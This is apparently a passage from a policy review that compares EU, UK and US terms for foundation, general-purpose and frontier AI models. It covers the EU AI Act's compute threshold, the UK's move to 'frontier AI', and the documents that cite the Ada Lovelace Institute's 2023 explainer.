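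### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act has a higher tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly what the explainer calls frontier models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3% of that. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

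The EU chose compute as its measure despite doubts like those the institute raised in 2023. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

By 2026 more models were nearing the threshold, mainly because developers were using more compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

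The explainer's category of frontier models changes automatically as better models appear, while the Act's fixed threshold keeps old models in and lets in more new ones each year. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until it does, the legal category will keep moving away from what most people mean by "frontier".

### The law in late 2026

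The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left these definitions (Articles 3(63), 3(66) and 51) unchanged. It redefines "safety component" and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. It also delays the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, so the company with the BERT-based ranking program doesn't have to meet them yet. Mayer Brown confirms that the 10²³ criterion was also still in use in July 2026.

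The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

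Under the amendment, the difference between a model and a system also affects who enforces the Act. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore oversees ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, while national regulators still oversee Duolingo Max, which Duolingo built on OpenAI's model.

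The wording is still not entirely consistent about how generative and general-purpose AI relate. Recital 99 of the Act calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI models, which suggests that the general-purpose category is broader. But a new annex, which lists types of AI for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, has an entry for "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Read literally, that makes every system built on a general-purpose model generative. The annex doesn't change the legal definitions, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 explainer was more accurate in saying that the categories overlap.

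## How do its terms compare with UK government usage, and who has used the explainer?

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its explainer in 2023, while UK ministers were moving from the term "foundation model" to "frontier AI". Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so ministers could change their terms without amending a law.

### From "foundation model" to "frontier AI"

The March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* defined AI by two properties. As Gajjar explains, "adaptability" means that a trained system often finds patterns its programmers didn't envisage, and "autonomy" means that some systems make decisions without a person's ongoing control. The definition was meant to cover AI in general, from a bank's loan model to GPT-4.

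The Foundation Model Taskforce, announced the following month, had a narrower subject. The government wanted "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, and intended the £100 million for infrastructure and public service procurement. According to Gajjar, academics thought "sovereign capabilities" could mean anything from building a British model from scratch to licensing someone else's on suitable terms. This was largely industrial policy, and the term "foundation" suited it because the government wanted something that British companies and public services could build on.

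In June the prime minister announced a global summit on AI safety, and by September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, set up to test new types of AI. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The switch from "foundation" to "frontier" came as the government's focus moved from acquiring these models to checking whether they were safe.

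The explainer's glossary entry for "frontier model" notes that the UK government used the term, and names Ian Hogarth, chair of what was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government published its own definition two months later, on 25 September, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event. The introduction described frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), published a month later, called this "the government's chosen definition".

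The summit document's glossary also includes Stanford's definition of a foundation model, and describes frontier AI models as "most often" foundation models. The Ada Lovelace Institute had treated all frontier models as a subset of foundation models. The government's wording allows for a future system that is highly capable and general but is not a foundation model.

The government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper used another set of terms. It divided the most advanced models into "highly capable general-purpose AI" and "highly capable narrow AI", and defined both as foundation models. That contradicts the explainer, which treats narrow AI as the opposite of a foundation model. But the government's narrow category makes some sense, because a model trained on a very large amount of protein data might be adaptable to many tasks in biology and useless for anything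 else.

After the change of government in July 2024, the King's Speech referred to "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The AI Security Institute kept "frontier AI", as in the title of its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Elsewhere ministers often just say "AI". The UK government's January 2026 progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* has a chapter on laying "the foundations to enable AI", referring to infrastructure and data, not models.

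### Two meanings of "frontier"

Under the UK definition, whether a model counts as frontier AI depends on how it compares with the best models available. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as the explainer, instead defined the term by the danger a model could pose. According to the law firm Bristows' commentary, *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, the paper's contributors came from AI developers and policy organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The commentary quotes the paper's definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper's examples included helping non-experts to design biochemical weapons, spreading disinformation on a large scale with little effort, and carrying out damaging cyberattacks.

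*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed risk assessments before a model's release, outside scrutiny of its behaviour and continued monitoring afterwards. It also considered requiring developers to get a licence. The danger-based meaning fits these proposals better, since being the best model on the market isn't in itself a reason to need a licence.

Suppose a developer openly releases a leading model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a year later ten better models exist. The old model is still at the frontier if the frontier is defined by danger, but not if it is defined by rank. Anyone who downloaded the model can still use it. A new model might also lead the field without being able to do anything especially dangerous. Neither definition covers a narrow model that designs toxins, because both require a general model.

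The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, covers the toxin case by adding a category, "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities", which it lists as in scope alongside frontier AI. But it puts "sub-frontier foundation models" out of scope with no exception for dangerous ones, so the summit would not have covered the overtaken model.

Bristows says much of the summit's focus drew on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but the government left danger out of its definition. It expected the most dangerous capabilities to appear at the frontier, and in some cases in narrow AI, though that prediction could be wrong. Danger would also have been hard to use as a criterion. The government acknowledged that researchers and users often discover abilities that pre-release testing missed, and that better prompts and tools can add new ones cheaply. A developer might therefore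 be unable to show that its model could never do anything dangerous.

Rank is easier to judge, but "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous in a document that people will read for years. If "today" means October 2023, many unremarkable models now qualify as frontier AI, whereas if it means the day of reading, the examples need regular updating. The government's discussion paper, last updated in April 2025, still gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, although Google had dropped the name Bard more than a year earlier.

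*AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, combined the government's definition of frontier AI with the danger condition and concluded that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 qualified. The UK government, however, had named the models behind ChatGPT among its main examples of frontier AI. Both organisations were preparing for the same summit, and their disagreement about such well-known models shows that the term was not yet precise enough for a law.

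The explainer's entry covers only the meaning based on rank and does not mention danger. That was reasonable because the rival definition had only just appeared, but a reader who relied on the entry would have missed why some people wanted to license these models.

### Do the American, European and British names mean the same thing?

The American term "foundation model", the EU's "general-purpose AI" and the British "frontier AI" all apply to GPT-4, but many other models don't fit all three.

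UK authorities used more than one term. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, defined foundation models in *AI Foundation Models* (2023) as AI trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, crediting the Stanford report. The CMA published this definition a week before the government's definition of frontier AI. The table compares both definitions with the European Commission's 2025 indicative test for general-purpose AI models.

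| Model | Foundation model (CMA) | General-purpose AI model (European Commission) | Frontier AI (UK government, October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | No, because GPT-4 had overtaken it |
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | Unclear, because OpenAI has not published its training compute | No, because the government considered it narrow AI |
| BERT | Probably | No | No |

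Two British public bodies classified DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, differently within about five weeks. The CMA treats image generators as a type of foundation model, distinguished from language models by their training data. The UK government called DALL·E 3 narrow AI, like the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because it could not perform as many kinds of tasks as a language model. Both views are defensible, since DALL·E 3 makes only pictures but people can use it for advertising, teaching or deception.

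American usage also varied. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "dual-use foundation model" for large, broadly applicable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. This definition is close to Anderljung and colleagues' "frontier" and much narrower than Stanford's "foundation model". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

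The terms therefore overlap most for the leading language models. A British and a European official discussing GPT-4 could probably ignore the difference, but they might disagree about whether their rules applied to BERT or to a small model that a start-up had adapted.

### Who has cited or reused the explainer

The most prominent citation of the explainer is in the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI, which cites it for the sentence that excludes AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 as narrow AI. The citation is slightly odd because, although the explainer supports the distinction between narrow AI and foundation models, it never mentions AlphaGo or AlphaFold, and its table lists DALL·E and DALL·E 2 as foundation models. DALL·E 3 did not exist when the explainer was published.

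Parliament's science office made more use of the explainer. Gajjar cites it seven times in the office's December 2023 briefing, mostly on how companies host and release their models. The main text cites both the explainer and the Alan Turing Institute's glossary for its description of foundation models, but the appendix cites only the Turing Institute for its formal definition. For "general-purpose AI", the briefing cites the article by Küspert and colleagues on the Ada Lovelace Institute's website and a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation.

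The briefing cites the explainer loosely in places. The explainer says that developers can use and fine-tune some models through an API. Gajjar changes this to "a user interface", which normally means something like ChatGPT's chat window. The briefing also cites the explainer on companies outsourcing data labelling, which the explainer doesn't discuss. Two of the institute's staff, Elliot Jones and Matt Davies, were among the briefing's external reviewers, but these slips remained. Their involvement makes the briefing weaker evidence of the explainer's wider reputation, since it is unsurprising that a document they reviewed cites their employer.

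POST, as the science office is known, also has an online glossary of AI terms, which does not mention the explainer. Like Gajjar's appendix, the glossary has a sentence in common with the explainer, listing chatbots, photo and video filters, and virtual assistants as uses of generative AI. The sentence in either text could have come from another source.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office, credits Stanford and the Ada Lovelace Institute for its glossary entry on foundation models. Most of the entry follows those sources. Its mistaken claim that foundation models are a type of generative AI does not follow either source, but the credit could lead readers to attribute the error to the institute.

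*A toolkit for Generative AI, data protection and intellectual property in digital cultural heritage* (Sichani, 2024), a guide for museums, archives and researchers, reuses the explainer most extensively. Its page on *Models* repeats several of the explainer's sentences almost word for word, including the explanation of "downstream", and does not credit the institute. Sichani also combines the explainer's two definitions, defining a foundation model as both trained on broad data and designed to produce varied outputs. The combined definition is close to the European Parliament's 2023 definition and removes the conflict between the explainer's main text and its glossary.

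The toolkit's page of *AI definitions* is less successful. It gives the European Parliament's draft definition of a general-purpose AI system, which is also in the explainer's glossary, and then attributes the Council's definition to the EU AI Act. Neither definition became law in that form. The page also calls generative AI a subset of general-purpose AI, which leaves out narrow generators such as StyleGAN. Sichani does repeat the institute's warning that the document is "a snapshot in time".

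The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the explainer in the first footnote of both its October 2023 evidence review on the public sector and the accompanying policy briefing. Both documents, and the institute's later project page on evaluation, describe foundation models as designed to produce a wide variety of outputs. The institute evidently preferred the definition in the explainer's main text to the Stanford one in the glossary. A copy of the policy briefing is on a California State Senate website, but that doesn't show that anyone there read the explainer.

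Similar wording does not necessarily show that a text drew on the explainer. In June 2026 the law firm RPC published a guide also titled *What is a foundation model?*, which defines a parameter in the same words as the explainer, as "a connection chosen by the language model and learned during training". The guide credits the CMA's 2023 report and does not name the institute. The explainer's glossary credits the definition to the website Life Architect, so RPC could have found it in either place.

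The explainer's documented users are a government department, a parliamentary office, a UN data centre and the institute itself. They used it as a convenient reference, and nothing in their documents suggests that it changed which terms they preferred. The government cited it while adopting "frontier AI", a term the institute had called contested.

### Are such broad terms useful?

There doesn't seem to be a published review of the explainer itself. Critics have focused on the vocabulary. Weeks before the AI Safety Summit, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for the event to look beyond frontier AI. The UK government had chosen to focus on misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international and domestic work, saying it did not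 want to duplicate existing efforts.

Critics complained that "frontier AI" left things out, but "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" are too broad, since each groups together models with very different risks. Legislators worried about fake photographs, unfair recruitment or help with making weapons could name those harms directly, in rules that would apply whether or not a program was a foundation model. A term like "a program that ranks job applicants" would also keep its meaning, whereas "today's most advanced models" refers to different models in 2026 than it did in 2023.

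Specific terms work less well for describing the duties of a developer that doesn't know what its customers will build. A duty to document a model makes sense whether a customer uses the model to build a recruitment tool or a language lesson, and a law needs a general term for the models this duty covers.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, defended the summit's focus, arguing that frontier AI has unusual qualities and can behave in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways. It added that this was no reason to neglect the problems of other AI systems. The argument is persuasive for a two-day meeting of about 100 people, which had to leave out most subjects, but less so for a regulator that may have to deal with all of them.

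The CMA chose a broad term for a different reason. It was asking whether a few companies might control the computing power, data and models that others need, and whether the results would mislead consumers. A merger that left businesses with only one supplier of language models would concern it even if every model involved were safe. For this work, it separated the "upstream" business of developing and supplying foundation models from the "downstream" services that use them, because a company like OpenAI competes in both. The CMA kept the term "foundation models" in its April 2024 update.
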